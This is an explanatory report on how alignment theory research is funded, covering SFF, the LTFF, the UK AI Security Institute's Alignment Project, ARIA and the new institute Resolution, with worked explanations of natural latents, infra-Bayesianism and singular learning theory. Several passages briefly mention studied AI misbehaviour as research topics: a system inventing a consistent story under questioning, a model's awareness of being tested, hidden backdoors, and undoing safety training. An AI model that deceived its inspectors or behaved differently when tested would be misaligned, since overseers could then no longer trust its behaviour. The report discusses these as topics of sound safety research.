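CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Kosoy's group, and AFFINE is the Agent Foundations Field Network. Sam Eisenstat used to work on MIRI's agent foundations team. MIRI and Ashgro each receive half of the award for his programme, so MIRI now supports him in much the way it declined to support the whole team in 2024.

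The seven awards total $1,667,000, or 4.9% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in the round. Under a looser definition of theory that included the Topos Institute, Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, the share would be about 6%. MIRI alone stood to receive $1,607,000, most of it as a matching pledge.

The Fairness Track's evaluators recommended nothing for any of the seven. The Freedom Track supplied $691,000 and the Main Track $634,000. Two of the six people on the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among MIRI's leaders when it closed its agent foundations team. However, SFF doesn't publish which evaluators within a track backed which recipients.

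These theorists got $342,000 under the simulated average, or 9.6% of the total recommended, compared with 4% to 5% in each of the two real tracks. Averaging seems to have helped them, although it hurt the theorist in the example with Ana and Ben. PIBBSS got nothing under the average, and nearly all its funding came from the Freedom Track. Support for independent theorists may therefore be broader than support for PIBBSS, though a few very high scores could also raise an average.

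Wentworth, Lorell and Payor received most of their money as advances before the full review, which took twelve evaluators months. Their advances totaled $540,000. The review added $58,000 for Wentworth and $100,000 for Lorell, but nothing for Payor, because his advance already exceeded the sum the evaluators recommended. The advances are approved quickly by "speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen.

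### Waiting for an answer

The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April, planned to announce the results in September, and expected to pay before the end of the year. An applicant who relied on the full review would wait five to eight months. Most speculation grants arrive within a month of approval, and more than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.

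No list of SFF's 2026 awards seems to be public yet. Its estimate of $20 million to $40 million for the year includes $6 million to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14 million to $28 million for the main round, where theorists would normally apply. SFF often gives more than it estimates, and its 2025 round went well beyond the expected $10 million to $20 million.

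The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave more in each year from 2023 to 2025 than it did in 2022. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its rounds distributed about $18 million in 2022, about $42 million in 2023 (including $9.62 million through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants), about $24 million in 2024 and nearly $35 million in 2025. But SFF held two main rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has held one a year since, so an applicant who just misses an award now waits a year for the next full review instead of about six months.

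Evaluators are also short of time. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, reports that the 2026 evaluators faced more than 200 applications and that SFF expected each of them to put in 30 hours, which allows at most nine minutes per application. He spent far longer, sometimes several times the expected hours, and still felt badly short of time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he had written that relying heavily on heuristics was unavoidable. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another 2026 evaluator calls the process slow and bad for applicants, but thinks the decisions probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

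Few people could assess new alignment mathematics in nine minutes, so an SFF evaluator is more likely to judge a theorist by reputation or a trusted friend's opinion. This favours people who are already well known, such as Wentworth, over newcomers with equally good ideas. In 2017, by contrast, Open Philanthropy relied on a detailed outside review when it increased its support for MIRI.

A good reputation with one panel may not help in later rounds either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells past recipients that they must apply again each round, that an earlier award doesn't guarantee another, and that different people will probably read the new application. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan on the Main Track, and none of them is among the named evaluators of 2025. The Freedom Track changed less, with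 Nell Watson and Mowshowitz serving in both years.

### Smaller and faster funds

For years, independent researchers usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Its grants to individuals are mostly in the tens of thousands of dollars and last from a few months to a year. In a 2021 guide for aspiring independent researchers, Wentworth wrote that he would earn about $90,000 that year. Each of his grant applications took about a day, and he usually heard back within a month. By 2023 the fund was telling donors that it was unusually short of money. It still supported theory, including with a $60,000 grant that paid for Dovetail's first cohort, but applicants could no longer assume that a sound proposal would soon be funded.

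Manifund, where PIBBSS raised money from the public, has also run a regranting programme since 2023. It gives chosen individuals budgets to fund projects on their own judgement. Grants are typically a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars and can be decided within days. As with the S-Process, a project needs only one enthusiastic backer, but an applicant has to know or attract the right person, and the budgets are rarely large enough to pay anyone for long.

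Independent researchers can also apply to general small-grant programmes, though the odds are poor. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications across all subjects, or about 6%. The organisers turned down some applications because they could not evaluate them in enough depth, and a proposal in agent foundations is likely to be rejected for the same reason.

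The newest option is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. It also uses the S-Process. *Lightcone Commons* announced about $20 million for the first round and the hope of a new round every three months. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they recommend, and the platform takes 3%. The application has four questions. Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons accepts individuals directly. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due about two months later. Evaluators may skip applications outside the areas they know, so a few might read a theorist's application carefully instead of twelve reading it in a hurry.

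Some of the same people are involved in several of these funding sources. Habryka has worked on grants for SFF, the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, and Mowshowitz evaluates for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Habryka also leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong and receives Wentworth's and Lorell's SFF awards. A theorist whose work doesn't convince this group therefore has fewer separate chances of funding than the number of funds suggests.

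### Wentworth and natural latents

Wentworth has used his grants to study why people who have never met divide the world into much the same things, such as trees, temperatures and songs, and whether an AI system would arrive at the same concepts. The LTFF gave him $30,000 in 2019 to work on a theory of abstraction and about $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing it. He and Lorell published the mathematics of "natural latents" in 2023 and a fuller paper in 2025.

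A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. Imagine a factory machine with three settings, which produce 5%, 20% or 50% faulty light bulbs. Nobody wrote down yesterday's setting, but two boxes of 500 bulbs from yesterday remain. The setting is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- anyone who knows the setting learns nothing more about one box by opening the other;
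- anyone can work out the setting from either box alone.

The second condition holds because a box will contain about 25, 100 or 250 faulty bulbs, and chance typically moves these numbers by only 5 to 11. The total number of faulty bulbs in both boxes fails both conditions. One box doesn't reveal the exact total, and the boxes still carry information about each other once the total is known. If the total is 205 and the first box has 110 faulty bulbs, the second must have 95.

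Now suppose a second inspector has never heard of settings and explains the faulty bulbs by the wear on a spring and the heat in the room. If the boxes give no further information about each other once her explanation is known, the explanation must determine the setting. If it fitted both the 5% and the 20% setting, finding 25 faulty bulbs in the first box would lead her to expect about 25 in the second instead of 100, so the boxes would still give information about each other.

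The argument survives small errors. Write Λ for the natural latent and Λ′ for the other inspector's explanation. Let ε be the information, in bits, that the boxes still share once Λ′ is known, and δ the uncertainty about Λ that remains after opening either one box. Then the uncertainty about Λ for someone who knows Λ′ is at most

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε + 2δ.

The result becomes relevant to safety when the second inspector is an AI system. If a human concept is a natural latent, and the system's internal variables fully explain the same observations, then some rule translates those variables into the human concept. Inspectors would then have reason to expect that they could recover the concept from inside the system, however strangely it organises its knowledge.

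This result does not yet provide a usable method. It assumes that the person and the system assign the same probabilities to what they observe, but a very capable system might predict much better than people do. It guarantees that a translation exists without showing how to find it. Many concepts that matter for alignment, such as harm or consent, may also not meet the two conditions. A factory setting leaves a clear trace in every box, but different examples of harm may have little in common that anyone could measure.

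Wentworth's case is the best evidence that a series of short grants can amount to long support. He worked on the same problem for the four years between his first LTFF grant and the mathematics of natural latents, and no single grant he is known to have held would have covered that period. But this is only one case, and Wentworth is well known partly because his funding continued. A theorist who ran out of money in the second year and took a job would probably have published nothing from which outsiders could judge the loss.

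Wentworth's recent support is also much larger than his early grants. He and Lorell were awarded a total of $488,000 in 2025. His own $258,000 would last about 15 to 22 months at the salaries Simplex advertises, or more than five years at the £36,000 a year that Dovetail pays.

### Kosoy and CORAL

Kosoy has had a wider mix of funders. MIRI supported her for several years, the LTFF funded some of her research, and she later led the learning-theoretic work at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit. Most recently she has been based at CORAL. There is little public record of the amounts before 2025. Her subject has hardly changed since she published her research agenda in 2018. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that could be used to prove that a certain kind of agent is safe.

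Her best-known work, much of it with Alex Appel, is infra-Bayesianism. Theories of learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which can't be true of a real agent because it is much smaller than its world. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave part of the world undescribed. It then chooses whatever does best in the worst case within that set.

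For example, an agent might know only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. One ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and each costs 45 cents. In the worst case, the agent would lose an average of 15 cents on the rain ticket or 5 cents on the dry one, so it won't buy either alone. It will buy both together, because they cost 90 cents and always pay $1. An agent that settled on a single probability would always find at least one ticket worth buying alone, even though it had no good grounds for that probability.

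Kosoy and Appel have since proved bounds on how much such agents lose while they learn, and published some of these results as academic papers from 2024 onwards. The theory has grown steadily over about eight years but remains far from any system that companies build. The group is also small for the size of its programme. Its $140,000 from SFF equals the bottom of the salary range that Simplex advertises for one scientist. In 2026 Kosoy mentored in PIBBSS's summer fellowship, and the best fellows had a chance of paid research at CORAL afterwards if funding allowed.

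### What independence costs

The case for paying researchers directly is strong when they already know what they want to work on. MIRI's theorists lost their jobs when its leaders lost hope in their subject, but no manager can close Wentworth's programme. An independent researcher also needs no office, recruitment staff or training course. A fiscal sponsor commonly takes 5% to 10% of a grant, and most of the rest can go to the researcher. By default, SFF requires recipients to release their work openly, which is a small burden for people who already publish on LessWrong.

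An independent researcher has to handle expenses and paperwork that an employer would normally take care of. SFF considers individuals only if they already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor when they apply. In the United States, a self-employed person pays both halves of Social Security and Medicare tax, or about $14,000 on the first $100,000, and usually arranges their own health insurance and pension. A grant doesn't normally come with a visa. The American visa for skilled workers requires an employer's petition, so a foreign theorist may be able to win a grant but not move to where the other theorists are.

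Looking for money also takes time away from research, as Abram Demski found after he left MIRI. Wentworth gave a more cheerful account of 2021, when funding was easier to get. The effect of isolation is harder to measure, but a theorist working alone has nobody to point out an error in a proof. Wentworth and Lorell's partnership may be one reason their work has progressed. Conferences such as Iliad's relieve the isolation for only about a week.

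The greatest risk may be dependence on one donor. All seven of the 2025 awards came from Tallinn. Shapira (2026), an SFF evaluator that year, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn led an early investment in the AI company Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted would have guessed 10% or more.

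Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI stalled. That may be true of work on current models, but it is doubtful for theory. A long slowdown could give ten-year research projects time to finish, but it would also leave their main donors with the least to give. Mowshowitz expects some people who sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public to become new donors. They would help theorists who now depend on Tallinn, but their money would come from the same industry.

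## Government money from the Alignment Project and ARIA

In 2025 the British government became another possible funder for theorists who didn't want to depend on Tallinn. That July the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund's partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, two Canadian research bodies and ARIA, the agency that also funds Dovetail.

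More partners joined in February 2026 and raised the total to £27 million. The largest contribution any of them has announced is OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), described in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. At that exchange rate the fund is worth about $36 million, slightly more than SFF recommended in total in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight came to about $12 million, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

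### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send in a short outline. More than 800 did so, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and gave each a research sponsor, an expert who spent three or four weeks helping improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel then judged the full applications, and 60 won grants.

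A shortlisted theorist therefore got much more expert attention than SFF's evaluators can give in nine minutes. A single enthusiastic supporter also had less influence at AISI than at SFF. AISI kept sponsors off its final panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to shape, and an application had to pass all five tests in UK AISI's *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and a team and budget likely to deliver. An unusual idea that one expert strongly supports and four do not understand would probably do better at SFF.

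AISI grouped its research questions by academic discipline. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, listed all eleven groups in *Fonds d'alignement* (2025). They run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first are information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory, and the last are experiments on monitoring AI systems and on attacking them to find their weaknesses. Agent foundations has no group of its own, but AISI also invited proposals from outside the list.

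Many plans for safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, as in the debates that Iliad teaches. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asked when such supervision produces the result its designers want, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be.

### What the winners are working on

Ten projects that the funders or the recipients' institutions have described individually give an idea of the mix of theoretical and non-theoretical work. AISI highlighted three. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four in Canada, and Stanford MS&amp;E's *MS&amp;E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The tenth is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). The table counts a project as theoretical if its main product will be a mathematical model, a proof or a statistical theory, and as non-theoretical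 if it will be a system, a data set or an experiment.

| Project leaders | Main product | Theoretical? |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | economic models of rules and incentives for AI systems | yes |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | yes |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | an account of the data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | yes |
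| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | yes |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | a statistical theory of whether corrective training can be trusted | yes |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | statistical methods for estimating very rare failures | yes |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | simulated physics data for testing ideas about learning | no |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | a more predictable training method, tested at scale | no |
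| LawZero | an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible | no |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | techniques to counter a model's awareness of being tested | no |

Six of the ten count as theoretical. Jiang might not count under a stricter definition, since that project plans to adapt standard tools. Kahn and the Silverstein group could be added under a looser one, because their experiments use a good deal of theory. Institutions choose which grants to publicise, so the theoretical share of all 60 could be quite different. The count leaves out Simplex, which acknowledges the fund's support in its latest paper.

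None of the six is working on agent foundations. Van Roy comes closest because, like MIRI's researchers, he asks how an AI system could end up with dangerous goals. But he starts from the training process, while they mostly started from idealised agents.

Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect what people do. One part of their project concerns memory, because engineers can make an AI system forget. An inspector could ask an AI system the same question a hundred times without it remembering its earlier answers, and a system that was making up its story might find it hard to stay consistent. Economists have had little reason to work out the theory of such situations, since human employees and witnesses can't be made to forget.

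Jiang studies failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. That result would only support the claim that the model fails on fewer than about 3 prompts in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. Statisticians have methods for this problem, such as making the rare event more common in a simulation and then correcting for the change. According to Brooks, people who evaluate language models rarely use them.

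The Canadian grants are the only ones of the ten with a published amount and length. Each is worth $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, with a possible second year. That is around £90,000, near the bottom of the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went out as grants, the 60 projects would average £450,000 each, so others must have received far more.

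### The terms compared with private grants

The length of a grant depends on which partner pays. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general but only 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly. It gave no reason, but the cause may be that the government's financial year ends in March, about four months after the planned November decisions. The general upper limit of 24 months is longer than a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant and equal to ARIA's limit for small mathematical projects like Dovetail's.

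Reporting requirements are much heavier than for a typical private grant to an individual. Recipients usually have a monthly call with their research sponsor, report against agreed milestones and write a final report. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. It used the same payment rule for its earlier Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. A university can wait a month for its money, but a small charity employing four researchers at Dovetail's rate of £36,000 a year would have to find £12,000 in wages each month before AISI repaid it. SFF pays its speculation grants in advance.

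People without a university post could apply, but it was difficult. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole period, which excluded most PhD students, though they could work on somebody else's project. After a webinar, AISI added that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. This is more lenient than SFF's rule that individuals must already have a fiscal sponsor when they apply. However, AISI also wanted evidence that applicants had delivered relevant work before, so the offer would suit somebody like Abram Demski better than a newcomer.

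The fund also doesn't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. This follows from AISI's plan for the field. UK AISI sketches the argument needed to show that an AI system is safe, looks for gaps in it, and tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an existing science. It then looks for experts in that science who don't yet work on alignment and pays them to solve the problem. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a core theme was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory. Like Riechers before Simplex, a complexity theorist who takes such a grant already knows the mathematics and needs help only with the link to AI.

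### No second round so far

When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it promised to open applications for the next round that summer. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* repeated the promise. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason for the change.

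AISI still leads the fund, but several of its alignment researchers have left, and it doesn't seem to have announced who now manages the grants from day to day. The fund's website still promises recipients an expert from AISI's alignment team to discuss ideas with. If the team has become much smaller, existing grantees may get less of this help than they expected, even though their money is safe. It is also too early to judge most of the research, since a two-year project that began in early 2026 will not finish until 2028.

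### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, launched it to find out whether mathematics could guarantee that AI systems behave safely.

For an electricity grid, one of ARIA's examples, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise requirement, such as keeping the chance of a national blackout in any year below one in a thousand. An AI system would design a controller and supply a proof that it meets the requirement, and a small, simple program would check the proof. Nobody would need to know the AI system's goals, because a controller that failed the requirement in the model could not have a valid proof. The guarantee would only be as good as the model, however. If the model left out ice storms, the proof would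 not cover them.

ARIA's teams check what an AI system produces, whereas Dovetail studies the system itself. Checking the output avoids the hardest questions in agent foundations. It works where people can write down exactly what they want, which is easier for a power grid than for advice to a government.

The programme originally had three parts. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, another would develop specialised AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to real machinery and infrastructure. ARIA hoped the applications would demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI, in which customers received checked solutions to particular tasks instead of open access to a general chatbot.

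In late 2025 ARIA dropped the specialised AI systems, explaining in *Safeguarded AI* that general models were improving so fast that better tools for them to use would achieve more. It then shifted the applications towards cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that companies might hold back the riskiest general-purpose systems, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. Since May 2026 the programme has had two parts, tooling and applications. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and hardware, and other teams to attack the results.

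Theorists in the programme lost little directly. ARIA promised the teams building the tools, whose work is closest to pure mathematics, that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change, and it has since expanded that part of the programme. Teams working on applications could finish their first phase, but ARIA cancelled the second phase they could have applied for and offered only a few of them the chance of an extension. One of the application teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The programme now offers no obvious next grant for such work unless it bears on security. Dovetail's money comes from ARIA's separate small grants, so the change doesn't affect it directly.

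Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, helped run the programme from before its launch and has succeeded Dalrymple as its director. He stays on as technical adviser.

### Do public funds push theory towards deliverables?

A theorist could object that all these funding terms favour research with a predictable product. Under its actionability test, AISI looks for "clear, tangible outputs" that could contribute to practical applications, policy or the development of safe systems. Recipients who can't complete a project may have to return part of the money. ARIA changed its aims when it thought cybersecurity was more urgent. Someone trying to define "agent" or "world model" can't predict what they will have by the third month, and may find after a year that the question was badly put.

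In its guidance to applicants, UK AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and longer-term effects, and that it accepted research papers as deliverables. It also warned applicants not to read its list of research questions as a ranking, explaining that many concern debate and other forms of supervision because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, argue that provable guarantees are fundamental to alignment. Lincoln's reason is that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". Random testing may miss a loophole that a capable system would search for and find.

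OpenAI made a broader case for conceptual and "blue-sky" research outside AI companies, arguing that today's dominant methods may not scale as expected. It also committed not to influence which projects are selected. But AISI lets each partner score applications by its own criteria, so theorists' chances may depend partly on which partner reads their applications.

The funders' reply is convincing for problems that somebody has already stated precisely. A mathematician can promise to find out whether a particular form of debate works, and a proof that it cannot work would be as good a deliverable as a proof that it does. Cifuentes's extension of an existing theorem would have fitted these terms well, but Dovetail's first cohort would probably have struggled with its monthly reports.

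AISI also wants new concepts. In its call to complexity theorists, it hoped for an idea that would do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. Claude Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain a message is, and defining it let him prove how far anyone can compress a message. For example, the results of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can be compressed to about 470 bits on average, but no further. Shannon developed the theory over several years while on salary at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. A grant of 4 to 6 months, paid only after milestones are met, would be a poor way to fund the search for another such idea. A two-year grant from one of the other partners would be better, but the applicant would still need to have much of the idea before applying.

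## Timaeus, a small institute that joined a larger one

Several of the researchers who left AISI's alignment team in 2026 combined with Timaeus, a small institute that applied singular learning theory to neural networks. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the institute in October 2023. Gietelink Oldenziel now directs Iliad. Timaeus had no central office at first. Its members held online seminars, met at workshops and conferences, and divided their effort between research and training new researchers. They chose singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, because they expected it to explain what large networks learn and how.

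### What singular learning theory measures

Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, a score for how badly it does on the training data. Singular learning theory measures how many settings of the weights near the trained one do almost as well, and how quickly that number falls as the allowed difference in loss shrinks.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². Any weight between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps the loss within 0.01 of its minimum. Cutting the permitted excess loss to a hundredth shrinks this range to a tenth of its width. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the same cut shrinks the range only to about a third. In general, the volume of good settings is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the permitted excess loss and λ is the learning coefficient. Here λ is 1/2 for the first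 loss and 1/4 for the second. A solution with a low coefficient counts as simple because its weights don't have to be very precise. In classical statistics every parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so counting parameters is enough to measure complexity. That fails for neural networks, where many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

Watanabe's main result describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs up every possible setting of the weights in the light of the data. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

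nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 5, and a complicated one has no loss and a coefficient of 20. After 1,000 examples they score about 55 and 138, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000 they score about 246 and 184, and it prefers the complicated one. The switch comes at around 6,600 examples. If real networks also change abruptly, inspectors would want to know when, because a network might acquire a dangerous way of behaving at such a point.

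Real training makes many small adjustments and does not weigh up every setting, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. In *Timaeus's First Four Months*, Hoogland (2024) listed whether the theory is useful in deep learning among the group's main uncertainties. Some later work addressed this. Urdshals and colleagues, in a paper listed on Timaeus's site, used the theory to connect a network's complexity with how far it can be compressed. Timaeus said in a recruitment notice that it was estimating a local version of the coefficient in larger language models. It was also investigating whether the coefficient could show how easily someone could undo a model's safety training, or reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

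### Timaeus's money

The same notice offered researchers and engineers a starting salary of $70,000 to $140,000. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure to join Timaeus. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and left academia in early 2025 to direct the institute's research.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, less than half of what it recommended for Sam Eisenstat's programme, although Timaeus had a staff to pay. The Freedom Track contributed $195,000, the Main Track $80,000 and the simulated average evaluator $1,000. Of the total, $70,000 was a speculation grant and $206,000 was a matching pledge. Without other donors, Timaeus would have had only the $70,000, enough to pay one researcher at the bottom of its salary range for a year. With the full match, it could have paid between two and four.

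In January 2026 Timaeus was recruiting researchers and engineers again, this time on contracts paying $50 to $100 an hour, to start by 1 March. An hourly contract lets an institute with uncertain income add people without promising them a year's work, but it is a weak offer to a mathematician with a permanent job.

### The launch of Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders and the AISI researchers announced a non-profit called Sequent. They soon discovered that a friend and former colleague of Geoffrey Irving was behind a formal-verification start-up that had taken the same name about a month earlier. Two weeks after the launch they changed the name to Resolution, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. The new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting awkward geometric shapes in a form that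 is easier to analyse.

Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads the organisation. According to Resolution, its founding team also includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. They planned to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley, and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

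They got slightly more than that from one donor. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, much faster than SFF's full review. The grant is about eleven times the size of Coefficient Giving's four earlier grants to MIRI combined, and more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

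The announcement gives no end date. Eighty people at an assumed average of $300,000 would cost $24 million a year, so the base funding alone would cover their pay for more than four years. The founders also expect to spend heavily on computing, which would shorten that period, and they intend to raise at least ten times as much if the first results are good.

By about the start of August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had completed its merger with Timaeus, found offices and hired nearly 30 people. It was looking for a chief operating officer to work alongside Irving. According to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, Resolution expects to have more than 60 staff within six months, far ahead of its original plan. The listing offers $198,000 for an operations post, well above the $140,000 at the top of Timaeus's earlier range for researchers.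 Resolution is also recruiting for a philosophy programme, according to a reposted copy of its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* listing. So far it has mostly published information about its people, money and plans, and it is too new for anyone to judge its research.

### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

The launch post has a section headed "Alignment is not on track", though its text makes the milder claim that this is unclear. Resolution argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, may arrive within a few years. AI companies mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it, then correct the problems they find. Their methods work, but give little insight into when they will fail. A company can observe a model during training and in its own tests, but then has to trust it with long tasks in the outside world. The founders want principled reasons,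 available before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well in the outside world.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, broadly agrees. In his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) wrote that companies can cope with the odd failures of present systems because they have learned to monitor and fix them. He thinks better techniques will be necessary once AI systems do much of the research and perhaps build their successors.

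One kind of reason the founders hope to find is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to produce one for networks. They aim to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change how engineers train models so that real training matches those assumptions as closely as possible. The other kind of reason is a better scientific understanding of how deep learning works, which Timaeus's mathematics is meant to provide.

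They also argue that small groups working separately are too slow. In their judgement, no existing alignment theory non-profit has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and the time left may be only two or three years, enough for four to six exchanges of ideas if groups hold one every six months. A large organisation can also afford the security that companies may demand before they share unreleased models, and the engineers needed to automate research.

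Murfet does not seem to have published his own account of why Timaeus should merge, but the launch post gives a reason based on his subject, singular learning theory. The theory might show when to intervene during training and which features of training have the most effect, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for. The founders compare this to finding the knobs without knowing how to set them. AISI's researchers worked on scalable oversight, which covers debate and other methods of supervising stronger AI systems. Those methods can identify the behaviour to aim for, but a proof that honest debate is the best strategy is useless if training never leads a network to that strategy. Each group therefore needed a result that the other was better placed to find. The two had already worked together, and say this was one of their main reasons for merging.

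Money and computing probably mattered too. Hoogland had argued in the title of a May 2025 post that AI safety should scale with compute, which would have been hard for an institute that rented its computing by the hour.

### Is a proof worth a thousand experiments?

The founders' most distinctive claim is that theory makes automated research easier to check. AI systems can produce experiments and plausible explanations faster than people can read them, so research becomes limited by the ability to tell real progress from apparent progress. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and even an informal near-proof is worth hundreds.

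The numbers are rhetorical, but the idea behind them is sound. If the honest side wins a thousand debates, that shows it beats the dishonest strategies used in those debates. A proof covers every strategy its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of, and a small program can check it if it is written in a formal language. As with ARIA's power grid, the difficulty lies in the assumptions. Resolution concedes that its theories will be toy versions of reality, and that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides. It plans to use both as filters, since a mistaken idea is less likely to survive both a proof attempt and a test than either one alone.

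The near-proofs deserve more suspicion, because no program can check an informal argument and a language model can write one that reads well but fails at a single step. The founders plan to have models from different families check each other's work. This should catch many slips but fewer shared misconceptions, since companies train their models on much the same text.

AI's recent record in mathematics makes the plan more credible than it would have been in 2024. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. AI has now disproved this, which means that some arrangements exceed his conjectured growth by a factor of a fixed power of n. The problem was famous,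 but Erdős had stated it exactly, and any proposed answer was either right or wrong.

An AI proof of another of Erdős's problems is perhaps more relevant, because its novelty lay in the choice of method. It uses the von Mangoldt function, which gives each power of a prime number p the value log p and every other number zero. The values of a number's divisors add up to its logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which make log 12. The function is standard in the study of primes, but it looked odd and unmotivated in this problem, and mathematicians had overlooked it out of habit and taste. The AI system found a good tool, but it did not have to invent it or decide what the problem was.

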